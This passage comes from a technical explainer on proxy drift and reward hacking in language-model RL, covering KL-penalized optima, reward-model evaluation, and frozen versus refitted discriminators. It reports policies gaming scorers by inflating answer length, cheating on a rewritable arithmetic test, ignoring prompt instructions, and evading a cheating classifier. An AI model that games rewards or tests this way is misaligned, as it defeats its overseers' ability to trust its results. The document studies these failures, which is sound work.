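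This is decent evidence against extreme errors in those two models, but it has gaps. A sample of 16,000 texts is unlikely to include outputs much rarer than one in 16,000, and RL can make such outputs common. The search maximized reward without requiring plausible text, so it could have missed a fluent exploit that would take far fewer nats to reach. Both models are also old, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors.

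Developers can rule out this failure by using a reward with a maximum. A discriminator's probability D and a rubric score expressed as a share of the available points both have a maximum of 1. The reward in *TAD*, log D − log(1 − D), has no maximum.

### Errors that compete with quality

The reassuring theorem about light tails assumes that error and quality are independent, but Kwa and colleagues write that independence "seems to be violated in practice". For example, suppose annotators often took a confident tone as a sign of expertise. A reward model trained on their choices would give a medical answer a higher score after someone deleted its caveats. If the caveats were necessary, deleting them would both increase the error and reduce the quality.

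A limit on an answer's length can force a similar choice, because every sentence that flatters the user takes up space that could have held information. A limit on KL divergence can do the same. In a toy model by Kwa and colleagues, a policy can change three things: the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits the scorer, and how extreme those exploits are. When the policy is already at the KL limit, it can still raise its average proxy score by making the exploits more extreme, but it must offset the added KL by exploiting less often or giving up some quality. If the exploits already account for most of the proxy score, giving up quality lowers that score less.

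Wang and colleagues describe the underlying problem as compression. A scorer reduces the many components of quality, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to one number, so very different answers can receive the same score. In their example, a flawed scorer rates a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. Selection on that score then does not favor the proof, and training can favor the fabricated argument if it is easier to produce.

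### How a rare shortcut takes over

A shortcut can be almost absent from the starting policy's outputs and still dominate after training. The KL-penalized objective from the first section has an exact solution that shows how. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another must leave the objective unchanged, so any difference in reward has to equal the difference in penalty. The result is

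π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the proxy score of output y. Now suppose that outputs with a certain shortcut score A points higher than otherwise similar outputs without it. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the shortcut by exp(A/β).

Suppose a shortcut appears in 1% of outputs, so its odds are 1 to 99, and it has an advantage A of one point. With a penalty of β = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the shortcut appears in about 7% of outputs. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the shortcut appears in 99.6%. Only the ratio of A to β matters, so an advantage of a tenth of a point at β = 0.01 has the same effect as one point at β = 0.1.

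The KL penalty protects only weakly against scoring errors because it depends on how unlikely outputs were under the original model, whether or not they are harmful. If 1% of the original model's outputs use a shortcut, training can make every output use it while increasing the KL divergence by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. For a shortcut that starts in one in a million outputs, the increase is at most 13.8 nats.

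A slightly larger example reproduces the whole rise and fall. Suppose the starting policy writes three kinds of answers:

- plain answers, 89.9% of the total, with quality 0 and proxy score 0
- good answers, 10%, with quality 1 and proxy score 1
- confident but wrong answers, 0.1%, with quality −1 and proxy score 2

The formula gives the optimal policy for each penalty weight.

| Penalty weight β | Good answers | Confident but wrong | KL (nats) | Average proxy score | Average quality |
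|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 3% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 59% | 10% | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 58% | 4.2 | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 6.9 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

At first, the proxy score improves mostly because good answers replace plain ones, so quality rises too. The odds of a wrong answer grow faster than those of a good one throughout, but they start so low that this has little effect early on. Once plain answers are scarce, the score rises mainly by replacing good answers with wrong ones, and by then the covariance of quality and proxy score has turned negative.

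The loss came from a change in how often the policy produced answers that the scorer gets wrong. The scorer rated each kind of answer the same in every row, so its errors did not grow. No error was larger than three points, so heavy tails did not contribute to the loss.

A real run can do better than this because it may stop long before reaching the optimum, and because it can only reinforce a shortcut it has sampled. A batch of 1,000 answers will contain about ten examples of a shortcut with a 1% starting rate, and probably none of a one-in-a-million shortcut. A run can do worse if it drops the KL term, as many do, because it then has no finite optimum of this kind and can continue until the highest-scoring behavior has replaced everything else.

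A scorer is also least likely to be right about rare outputs. In Gao and colleagues' comparisons, which contain at most 200,000 answers, a kind of answer that occurs 0.1% of the time would appear about 200 times, and one that occurs once in a million would probably not appear at all. The reward model has to estimate its value from similar answers. The policy will avoid outputs whose estimates are too low and learn to produce those whose estimates are too high. Wang and colleagues say that strong optimization pushes a policy toward outputs that the scorer's training data barely covers, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

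### Predicting which traits spread

Under the odds formula, a behavior's prevalence after RL depends on its prevalence before RL and how much the reward favors it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of this idea, which comes from population genetics, on actual post-training runs. A behavior's prevalence after supervised fine-tuning, the stage before RL, helped predict its prevalence after RL, but RL could change it dramatically. Adding the behavior's selective advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate.

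The report also applies the same update to the reward itself:

rate of increase in reward = constant × standard deviation of reward within a group

Reward climbs quickly while answers to the same prompt still get widely different scores, then levels off near the best score the starting model could already reach in a number of tries. After fitting the equation's constant on a single run, the researchers compared predicted and actual gains for each component of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation was 0.79, higher than for a prediction based on the starting model's best score alone. This is a good result for such a simple equation, but it measures only how well the equation predicts reward. The equation doesn't separate score differences due to quality from those due to the scorer's mistakes, so a noisy or exploitable scorer can also produce a fast-rising curve.

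Selection is only part of what RL does, since a policy can also get better at a strategy it already uses. *Select and Improve* (2026) compares the two in reasoning tasks and finds that improvement can be secondary, with much of the gain coming from choosing among strategies that were present in the pretraining data. The chosen strategy can differ from problem to problem. When selection accounts for most of the gain, the arithmetic of odds should describe most of what happens, but it will underestimate a shortcut that becomes more effective during training.

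On December 3, 2026, Apollo Research and coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, so that developers can find the pressure responsible for an unwanted trait and change that pressure instead of suppressing the trait. The researchers checked the framework on several RL pipelines.

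One of its predictions is that, with compute fixed, training on more varied tasks should favor strategies that work across many of them, such as reasoning about what will earn reward. The likely reason is that these strategies are reinforced more often. If a run has 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on one of them gains from about 1% of the updates, while a strategy that works on every kind gains from all of them.

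*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking reasoning that is rare at the start can still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the training must be, and the boundary between dominating and not dominating is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. We can't tell from a toy model where current language models lie relative to that line.

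A flaw in a learned scorer should affect training more when it applies to answers to more of the prompts. If the scorer overrates flattery in answers to every kind of prompt, every batch can reinforce flattery, whereas only tax questions can reinforce an error confined to answers about tax law. We should therefore expect drift to begin more often with general features of style than with errors about particular subjects. A varied set of prompts would also make subject-specific errors less damaging.

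### Why accuracy is a weak guide

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer a higher score. This can be misleading, as two of the scorers above show. The scorer with equal amounts of quality and random noise orders only 75% of pairs correctly, yet selecting by it never lowers average quality. The scorer in the table orders 98.9% of the starting policy's pairs correctly, excluding ties, but strong selection by it ruins the policy. All its mistakes involve answers that make up one in a thousand of the starting policy's outputs, so they barely affect its accuracy.

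In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy matters in practice. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold scorer with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gold score after optimizing against the proxy with the gold score after optimizing against the gold model itself, to find what share of the possible gain the proxy delivered.

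Proxies that agreed more with the gold model on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, tended to deliver more of the gain. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, run here without a KL penalty. But proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results. These correlations may also overstate the relationship, because randomly flipped labels are a fairly harmless kind of error, and a reward model trained on human choices can also learn biases that all the annotators share.

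How informative accuracy was depended heavily on which answers the test compared. It was most informative for best-of-n when the test paired middling answers with poor ones, and for PPO when it paired very good answers with middling ones. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO optimizes harder, so more of the policy's answers are ones the gold model ranks highly, and the proxy's mistakes on those answers matter more. Testing on answers from the model they were going to optimize gave no consistent benefit. This makes sense if the important answers are ones the model seldom writes until it has been optimized.

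Accuracy on one kind of prompt was also a poor predictor of results on another. With best-of-n, results on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.24 with accuracy on code. With PPO, even the correlation between accuracy on mathematics and results on mathematics was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one type of prompt changes the policy's behavior on others, which doesn't happen with best-of-n.

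In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 publicly available reward models in mathematics, where the gold score comes from correct answers, not another learned model. They used each reward model to select from up to 1,024 solutions per problem, then fitted one curve to the proxy scores and another to the gold scores. Their measure of overoptimization, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve. They then checked how well different accuracy tests predicted γ.

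Scores on a test modeled on the mathematics part of RewardBench had almost no predictive value, with an r² between 0.01 and 0.03. People wrote its correct solutions, and a version of GPT-4 without preference training wrote the incorrect ones. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while a model's step-by-step solutions averaged 407. A reward model could score well by recognizing whether a person or a model wrote a solution, without checking the mathematics.

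Reward models can learn to rely on surface cues during their own training. *RightDiff* (2026) compares two language-model judges over 200 training steps. One was rewarded only for naming the winner of each comparison, while the other was also rewarded for identifying the right differences between the responses. Both became about equally good at naming winners, but the first judge's reasons steadily got worse. A policy trained against that judge could presumably win by supplying the cues alone.

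Better tests predicted γ much more accurately. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step and drew each incorrect solution from a randomly chosen model, r² rose to between 0.60 and 0.82. It reached 0.84 to 0.94 with three correct and three incorrect solutions per problem, all from a variety of models. Restyling the same solution helped far less than using different ones. In tests with one correct and three incorrect solutions, r² was at most 0.21 when the incorrect solutions were restyled versions of the same one, compared with 0.74 to 0.92 when they came from different models. Wen and colleagues likewise found that accuracy was more informative with several answers per prompt, even when the total amount of annotation stayed the same.

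The high figures deserve some caution because they come from 14 reward models, one subject and a search over 16 test designs. γ also measures how far the proxy and gold curves separate, which isn't quite the same as proxy drift. For example, the noisy scorer that never lowers quality would have a γ of 1 if γ were calculated on raw scores. Kim and colleagues also found that the test that best predicts γ isn't always the best predictor of the trained policy's performance. One design with an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for performance after PPO, while another design exceeded 0.83 for performance. They recommend using γ to help design tests, but not as the goal. Measuring γ directly also takes a lot of compute, since a single reward model in their experiment required more than 500,000 model calls.

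## Rewarding a policy with a frozen discriminator

Developers fit a discriminator to distinguish the references from the policy's outputs at that time. If they then freeze the discriminator and train the policy to raise its score, the policy changes, but the score still compares the references with the old policy. At first, this training can help the policy imitate the references. With more training, the policy can overshoot the references or produce outputs unlike anything in the discriminator's training data.

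### What an ideal discriminator computes

Suppose half of the fitting data comes from the references and half from the policy. Take one kind of output, which makes up a share p of the references and a share q of the policy's outputs. With the cross-entropy loss from the first section, outputs of this kind contribute

−p log D − q log(1 − D)

where D is the discriminator's probability that such an output is a reference. Raising D reduces the first term and increases the second. The loss reaches its minimum where the two effects cancel, at p/D = q/(1 − D). Solving for D gives

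D = p / (p + q)

Damani and colleagues credit this formula to the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which train a generator and a discriminator against each other. A real discriminator only approximates the formula, because it has limited training data and may receive only some features of each output.

The formula is equivalent to D/(1 − D) = p/q. The score therefore reflects how much more common a kind of output was among the references than among the policy's outputs at the time of fitting, and doesn't measure quality. If 2% of human answers contain a typing error and 0.1% of the policy's do, a discriminator that detects only typing errors assigns D = 0.95 to an answer that contains one. An excellent explanation gets 0.5 if people and the policy produce it equally often, and 0.25 if the policy produces it three times as often.

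Such a reward can still improve quality for a while. When the references are better than the policy's outputs, many of the differences between them are faults in the outputs, and training the policy to raise D corrects those faults.

### Overshooting the references

Suppose people write long answers 40% of the time and the starting policy does so 10% of the time. An ideal discriminator whose only input is length scores long answers 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 and short ones 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4. The policy's mean reward starts at 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44. Training then makes long answers more common.

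| Policy's share of long answers | Mean reward | AUC, frozen discriminator | AUC, freshly fitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 40% (same as people) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The AUC figures count each tie as half a correct ordering. At the start, for example, 36% of random pairs contain a long human answer and a short policy answer, and the discriminator orders these pairs correctly. Another 58% are ties, so the AUC is 0.36 + 0.58/2 = 0.65.

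When 40% of the policy's answers are long, it matches people exactly, and training should stop. But long answers still score 0.8 and short ones 0.4, because the discriminator is frozen. In a GRPO group with one long answer and three short ones, the long answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each short one gets −0.58, whatever the policy's overall share of long answers. Training keeps pushing the policy toward long answers until every answer in a group is long.

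By then the mean reward is 0.80, while human answers would average 0.56. The policy is also easier to detect than at the start. A classifier fitted on its new outputs would give long answers 0.29 and short ones 1, since only people still write short answers, but the frozen discriminator scores long answers higher.

A KL penalty could in principle stop the policy in the right place. If the reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(p/q), the optimal policy from the previous section becomes

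π ∝ q × (p/q)^(1/β)

With β = 1, q cancels and the optimal policy is p, the human distribution. A smaller β makes the policy overshoot p. In the length example, the optimal share of long answers is 80% at β = 0.5 and above 99.9999% at β = 0.1. Real runs often use a β well below 0.1. Wiliński and colleagues set β to 0.01 and use log D as the reward. With those settings, the formula would multiply the odds of a long answer by 2^100. GRPO rescales rewards, which changes the exact number, but a penalty this small would do almost nothing to prevent overshooting.

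### Why an AUC below 0.5 is a warning

If the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the references, every scorer has an AUC of 0.5, apart from sampling noise, because each comparison is between two draws from the same distribution. An AUC of 0.20 therefore rules out a match as firmly as 0.80 does. Reversing the frozen discriminator's verdicts would turn 0.20 into 0.80, so the best possible discriminator has an AUC of at least 0.80. An AUC of 0.5 shows less, since a scorer that measures only length would have that AUC on a policy that matches people's lengths and differs from them in everything else.

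A low AUC doesn't prove that quality has fallen. If long answers were better, the policy that wrote only long answers would imitate people poorly but might be more useful.

Some researchers cap the reward to discourage reward hacking. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a model to write messages that a particular person could have written. A language-model judge compares the model's message with the real one and rates, from 1 to 7, which of them the person wrote, with higher ratings favoring the model's message. The reward treats ratings of 6 and 7 as 5, so the policy gains nothing from a rating above 5. The researchers added this cap because they considered such ratings a possible sign of reward hacking, and they had seen this kind of hacking in preliminary experiments.

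Even with the cap, people comparing chat messages picked the model's message as the real one 57% of the time (±5 points). A perfect imitator would be picked half the time, so the policy may have overshot slightly. On Reddit comments, the figure was 50%.

A classifier used as a penalty can fail in the same direction. *HACKTRACE*, a coding study by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), used a text classifier to penalize cheating. The classifier's AUC on the policy's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240.

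### A frozen discriminator that rewarded length

Wiliński and colleagues ran the most informative test of freezing the discriminator. Their 4,000 reference answers came from GPT-5.1, which answered each of 2,000 prompts once for an adult and once for a child. They first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to imitate these answers, then used RL to raise the model's score from a discriminator, with a separate discriminator for each audience.

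The discriminators don't read the text directly. They use eight features of each answer:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from another language model
- five numbers that give the answer's mix of topics, which an algorithm extracted from the texts
- length in tokens, divided by 2,048

Each discriminator is a logistic regression. It multiplies the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products by fitted weights, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. There are only 44 weights, so the researchers could inspect them for shortcuts.

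The weights on length were +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children, and the weights on squared length were +2.75 and +0.88. Through these terms alone, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens would raise D from 0.50 to about 0.91 for adults and 0.89 for children. The full effect also depends on the other features. For example, extra length raised D less in answers with high helpfulness scores and more in answers with high harmlessness scores.

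Two runs of 1,250 updates started from the same fine-tuned policy. One kept the discriminators frozen, while the other kept refitting them on the policy's recent answers. Between the first 50 updates and the last 50, the average answer in the frozen run grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the references averaged 532. With refitting, it grew only from 553 to 648.

By the end of the frozen run, the discriminators' average AUC on held-out prompts was 0.076 (0.094 for adults and 0.057 for children). In the retrained run, it started at 0.522 and ended close to 0.54. The frozen run began with the same fitting procedure, so its AUC probably also started near 0.52. Because its discriminators never changed, the AUC could fall that far only if the policy's answers came to score higher relative to the references. Reversing the discriminators' scores would give an AUC of 0.924, so the policy's answers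 had gone from nearly indistinguishable from the references on these eight features to very easy to detect.

Answer quality also fell when the discriminators were frozen. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each policy's answers with those of the original Instruct model. Excluding ties, the fine-tuned policy won 79.0% of comparisons before RL. After RL, it won 85.8% with retrained discriminators and 58.1% with frozen ones. In a direct comparison, the policy trained with retrained discriminators beat the one trained with frozen discriminators 84.2% of the time.

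This is a clear case of proxy drift, because the score rose while an independent judge's verdict got much worse. A judge's bias toward long answers can't explain the result, since it would have helped the frozen run. The main weakness is that the comparison uses only one pair of training runs, and the published confidence intervals don't include variation between runs.

### Why the answers grew

Simple overshooting doesn't fully explain this experiment. The policy in the earlier example began with too few long answers, but here the fine-tuned policy's answers were already about as long as the references when RL began, and the discriminators could barely separate those answers from the references.

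Extrapolation is a likelier cause. When p and q are both zero, the formula for D gives 0/0, so the fitting data don't determine the score of outputs that neither source produces. A real classifier still scores them by extending a trend in the fitting data. If references tend weakly to be longer, given the same topic and helpfulness, the classifier can learn a positive weight on length. It then applies that weight to answers much longer than nearly all the references. Because the weight on squared length is also positive, each additional token counts more as an answer grows.

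Wiliński and colleagues also ran both versions starting from the original Instruct model and repeated all four runs without the length feature. The table gives win rates against the original model.

| Starting policy | Length among the features | Frozen | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the references | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original Instruct model | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the references | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |
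| Original Instruct model | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |

The researchers judged the runs with and without length in separate batches, so comparisons within a row are the safest. Freezing the scorer made little difference without length, and did serious harm only when the scorer included a feature the policy could easily increase. The policy can always add words, but it usually has to give at least some real help to raise a helpfulness score. Removing length requires knowing in advance that it will be the problem, and the researchers could see the shortcut only because they had chosen a few named features.

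When training started from the Instruct model, answers did not grow out of control, even with length included and the discriminator frozen. The final AUC was 0.57 for adults and 0.66 for children, so the policy never overshot on average. The difference in quality was also small, and the policy from the retrained run won 53.4% of direct comparisons, with a confidence interval that included 50%.

This is plausibly because the Instruct model's answers differed more from the references. In its retrained run, the AUC started at 0.831, so the discriminators had substantial differences to reward. After fine-tuning, the remaining differences were small, and RL amplified the weak trend the discriminators had found. If this is right, a frozen discriminator is riskier after good imitation training than before it, though two starting points aren't enough to establish that as a rule.

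### Discriminators that read the whole text

A discriminator that reads the full text can fail in the same way. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. Their discriminator, a language model that outputs a single score, learns through the Bradley–Terry loss to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the small model's answer to the same prompt. With this loss, an ideal discriminator ranks answers to a prompt by p/q, so the argument about the old policy still applies.

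For the frozen version, the researchers fine-tuned the small model on GPT-5-Chat's answers for one pass through the data. They then held the model fixed and trained the discriminator on its outputs for two passes. Finally, they froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 RL steps, the small model was producing excessively long answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's answers to the main test prompts averaged 329. A version that kept training the discriminator showed no such failure over thousands of steps.

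Once again, the policy probably didn't start out writing answers that were too short. Models that Chi and colleagues trained only by imitation averaged 318 to 329 tokens on the same test prompts. Evidence may accumulate over a text, so that each extra paragraph in GPT-5-Chat's style adds a little to the score. The paper shows that the policy moved away from the model it was supposed to imitate, but it gives no quality scores for the frozen run, so it doesn't show how much worse the answers became.

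Reward models trained on preferences can also score longer replies higher. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot to hold natural, empathetic conversations. They fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter reward model called WorldPM, which then picked the preferred reply in 98% of test pairs. When they used it as a reward, reply length rose sharply within a few steps until it reached the maximum allowed. In the reward model's training data, the preferred replies were typically longer than the rejected ones.

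Zhang and colleagues' human-likeness classifier failed in a different way. It was a language model fine-tuned to classify replies as written by a person or a machine, and the policy received a reward of 1 for each reply the classifier labeled human. The team built two versions, one that took only the reply as input and one that also took the conversation before it.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out replies | Accuracy on hard examples | Result when used as a reward |
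|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% | Severe reward hacking |
| Reply and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% | Usable |

With the reply-only classifier, the policy learned to write natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation. A reply can look human on its own and still make no sense as an answer, and this classifier couldn't detect the mismatch because its input didn't include the conversation. A discriminator can make a policy match the references only in properties it can detect from its input. The paper doesn't give a quality curve for this run, so the evidence is the researchers' description of what went wrong.

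The accuracy figures would have led developers to choose the wrong classifier. The hard examples were outputs that had exploited a different judge, a prompted general-purpose language model, during earlier RL training. They therefore tested whether a classifier could recognize exploits that had worked on that judge, but the policy trained against the reply-only classifier found a different exploit.

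## Retraining the discriminator alongside the policy

Developers can keep the discriminator up to date by refitting it on the policy's latest outputs throughout the run, as Wiliński and colleagues did in their retrained runs. However, the reward then changes from step to step, which makes it harder to interpret and can make training unstable.

### The alternating loop

In each round, the policy writes a group of answers, often eight, to each prompt. The discriminator scores them, and GRPO or a similar rule updates the policy using the scores as rewards. The trainer then updates the discriminator on the new answers and the reference answers to the same prompts, each labeled as policy or reference. Some methods refit the discriminator before it scores the new answers, and some update it several times per policy update.

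The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. When a GAN generates images, its generator can learn directly from how small changes to an image would change the discriminator's score. That doesn't work for text, because sampling picks one whole token, which can't be changed slightly, so language-model trainers treat the score as a reward and use RL. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon had already used a discriminator's score as a reward in 2016, to train agents to imitate an expert. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that this approach inherited the instability of GANs.

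### Refitting punishes overshooting

In the example from the previous section, people write long answers 40% of the time and the starting policy does so 10% of the time. The table shows what happens if an ideal discriminator is always up to date.

| Policy's share of long answers | Score of a long answer | Score of a short answer | Mean reward, refitted | Mean reward, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
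| 10% (start) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 40% (same as people) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

At 70%, a short answer earns more than a long one, so the next update pushes the policy back toward 40%.

Refitting the discriminator can't correct a policy that has stopped writing short answers entirely. A short answer would score 1.00, but every answer in a group scores 0.29, so all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. If 1% of the answers were still short, about 8% of groups of eight would contain at least one, and the policy could begin to recover.

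Rewards from different steps of such a run aren't comparable, because the discriminator changes between steps. When the reward is D, the highest mean reward an ideal, up-to-date discriminator can give is 0.50, which a policy gets for a perfect match. A policy with far too few long answers gets 0.44, and one with far too many gets 0.45. A reward curve that rises slowly from 0.44 to 0.50 and then flattens may therefore reflect complete success. A mean well above 0.50 suggests that the discriminator is lagging behind the policy or missing something.

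A flat curve near 0.50 isn't proof of success, though. A discriminator that has learned nothing also gives everything 0.50.

### Multiplying by a correctness check

Damani and colleagues published the method VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) in July 2026. It combines a refitted discriminator with a check on the output, such as a program's unit tests. As noted earlier, an output that passes earns D and one that fails earns zero. The average reward is therefore the pass rate multiplied by the average D among passing outputs. The researchers fit the discriminator only on passing outputs, so if it is ideal, that average is

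1/2 − Δ/4, where Δ = sum over z of (p(z) − q(z))² / (p(z) + q(z))

z is whatever the discriminator receives about an output, and p(z) and q(z) are the shares of references and passing outputs, respectively, with that value. Δ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap. In the length example, a policy with 10% long answers has Δ = 0.09/0.5 + 0.09/1.5 = 0.24. That gives 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44, as in the table.

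Other functions of D correspond to other divergences, but some work badly with a correctness check that gives wrong outputs a reward of zero. With log D − log(1 − D), a correct output with D = 0.2 would earn −1.39, less than a wrong one, so training could make the policy less accurate.

Damani and colleagues argue that multiplying correctness by D makes correctness the primary goal. This is true of individual outputs, since any passing output earns more than any failing one, but less true of whole policies. A policy that always passes with an average D of 0.2 earns 0.20 on average, while one that passes half the time and matches the references perfectly, giving a D of 0.5, earns 0.25.

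The method needs several safeguards to stay stable. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps. After that, it is updated only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80%, which stops it from getting too far ahead of the policy. Half of the policy outputs it trains on are recent, and the rest are a random sample of all passing outputs so far. A "feature map" also limits what the discriminator receives. For code, it removes the policy's reasoning. For stories, another language model replaces the text with a short description of plot, style and tone.

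### Bugs, stories and a flawed test

The bug-fixing task used 22,000 faulty Python programs with human fixes. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same level as RL on the unit tests alone reached. The policy trained only on the tests learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in its prompt not to. VARL's edits were close in size to the human fixes.

For stories, the check was a judge's preference for the policy's story over a human one, so it was a learned score too. According to a stronger judge, the policy's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, still far below the 50% that would mean parity with people. Training on the judge's preference alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but its stories had the ominous tone described earlier, and about 30% were overwritten or overly descriptive, compared with almost none from any other method.

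The third task was the arithmetic puzzle with the rewritable test. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly matching a policy trained on a test it couldn't change. Its final cheating rate was 1%. Without the discriminator, the rate stayed above 96% at all three KL penalty weights tried, including zero.

Cheating appeared in the VARL run around step 30, then quickly fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an output came from the policy. The formula for an ideal discriminator supports this. A language model wrote the reference solutions, and 10% of them cheated. If 96% of the policy's passing outputs cheat, a cheating output scores 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96) = 0.09 and an honest one scores 0.96.

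But the formula also predicts that cheating should settle at 10%, the same rate as in the references. If the policy cheated in 1% of its outputs, a cheating output would score 0.91 and an honest one 0.48. Something else must have held the rate down. Perhaps a policy that seldom cheats produces too few cheating outputs for training to reinforce. The protection depends on the references being mostly honest, because a discriminator trained on cheating references would reward cheating.

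### Looking right and being right

Damani and colleagues also trained policies on the discriminator's score with no correctness check. On bug fixing, the policy learned to make small edits like a person's, but its accuracy didn't improve. On the puzzles, it rarely cheated, but it barely got better at solving them. The size of an edit is visible in the text, but judging whether a fix works requires working out what the program does, so a fix can look human and still be wrong.

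This is a limit of those discriminators, not of the approach in general. If a task has one right answer and every reference gives it, an ideal discriminator works as a perfect checker. It gives wrong answers a score of zero because they never appear in the references. A discriminator can only reach this ideal if it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, tested this with larger discriminators and longer training. Their only reward was the score of a discriminator, a language model retrained alongside the policy, which received the prompt and final answer but not the reasoning. On four-digit multiplication, discriminators with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters matched RL on exact correctness. On the puzzle task that Damani and colleagues used, a 32-billion-parameter discriminator outperformed RL on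 the checker after 4,000 steps. VARL's puzzle runs used 3-billion-parameter discriminators and lasted only about 120 steps.

These results are impressive, but the comparison somewhat favors the discriminator. Bou and colleagues trained those runs for longer than the ones that used the checker. They also reported the best accuracy from regular evaluations during each run, so the checker affected which result was reported even though it played no part in the reward. Answers that are numbers or formulas also leave little room for style, so a discriminator has fewer irrelevant differences to learn.

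### Irrelevant differences

A retrained discriminator can become less useful as the policy improves. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in robotics. At first, the expert and the agent differ in ways that matter to the task, such as whether the arm picks up the block. As the agent improves, those differences shrink, and the discriminator has to tell images of the expert from images of the agent by other features, such as lighting or the starting positions of objects. The reward then contains little information about the task, and performance can get worse.

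In their simulations, an agent trained by standard adversarial imitation learned to lift a block but failed when two other blocks were in view. To fix this, they collected early frames from the expert's and the agent's episodes, before either had made progress on the task. Any difference between the two sets of frames is irrelevant to the task, so they penalized the discriminator for telling the sets apart. This penalty, combined with a rule that ended successful episodes early, brought the agent to expert level on four tasks where the standard method failed.

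Length plays a similar role in text. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator full stories instead of short descriptions, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories swung between longer and shorter, training became less stable, and the judge's reward was lower. A delay in the discriminator's response would explain the swings. By the time the discriminator learns that the policy's stories are too long, the policy has already overshot, and the correction can go too far in the other direction.

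Short descriptions fixed this, but they have a cost. The discriminator can't correct a fault that the description leaves out.

### Forgetting earlier faults

Refitting only on the newest outputs can also erase useful things the discriminator has learned. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that can answer correctly, invent facts or refuse to answer. If the policy often invents facts and an update then shifts it toward refusing, the next batches contain many refusals and few invented facts, so the discriminator may stop penalizing invention. The policy can then go back to inventing facts, and the two faults can alternate for a long time.

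Ma and colleagues replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from roughly the last 16 steps, while the policy still trained only on new answers. They tested this on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that learned to imitate GPT-5 Chat. Average scores from three judges were 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than with the method of Chi and colleagues, which uses only current answers, for the same amount of discriminator compute. Scores were higher in all 24 combinations of model, judge and test set, but many combinations share prompts and answers, so they amount to far fewer than 24 independent tests.

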